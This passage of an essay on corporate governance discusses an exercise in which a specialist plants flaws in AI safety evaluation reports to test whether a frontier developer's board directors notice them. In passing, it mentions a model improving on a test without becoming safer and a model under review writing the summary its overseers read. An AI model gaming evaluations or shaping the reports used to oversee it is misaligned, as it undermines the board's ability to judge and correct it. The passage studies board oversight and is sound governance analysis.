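The glossary of the code of practice is a good source of further flaws. It lists ways to show an evaluation is sound, such as using large enough samples, inspecting transcripts in detail and repeating tests under different conditions. The specialist can remove one of these from a report and see who notices. At least one flaw should be a missing document, because BP's directors never received promised figures on leaks and inspections.

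Comparing the individual answers with the vote would help the board decide what to fix. If five of eight directors found the flaw on their own and the board still approved the release, it had enough knowledge but discussed the report badly. If nobody found it, the board needs better training or another director.

Individual scores deserve less weight. A director who tossed a coin for each of the six reports would classify at least five correctly 11% of the time. If all eight directors on a board did this, there is a 60% chance that at least one would score that well. Requiring directors to identify the flaw makes a high score by luck much less likely, but six reports are still too few to rank the directors.

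Another weakness of the exercise is that directors who know a report may contain a planted flaw will read it more suspiciously than ordinary board papers. The company could avoid this by hiding a false report among real papers, but that would be a mistake, because directors might base a real decision on it and would have reason to distrust board papers afterwards.

Directors may also learn to spot the kinds of flaws the specialist tends to plant without getting better at finding others, much as a model can improve on a test without becoming safer elsewhere. Changing the specialist each time would help, but specialists can only plant flaws that someone has thought of, and a new model may fail in a way nobody has anticipated.

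The safety committee should hire the specialist for the exercise, because if management chooses the specialist or approves the flaws, it again controls a check on itself. The committee may struggle to find someone suitable, since few outsiders know enough about frontier models and some of those who do depend on developers for access.

Some directors will want to use AI to read the reports. AICD notes that Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has developed an agent to help its directors analyze board papers. It also quotes an Australian judge, Michael Lee, who warned against the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries. At a frontier developer, the model under review might write the summary. Directors could do half the exercise without AI and half with it, to see which flaws they miss when they trust a summary.

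Pressure is the hardest thing to reproduce in an exercise. A director risks nothing by pointing out a flaw in an exercise, but objecting to a real launch may anger colleagues and delay revenue. There is also no evidence here that directors who find planted flaws catch more real ones. Failing the exercise is more informative than passing it, because a director who misses a flaw while looking for one probably won't notice it in the papers for a real release.
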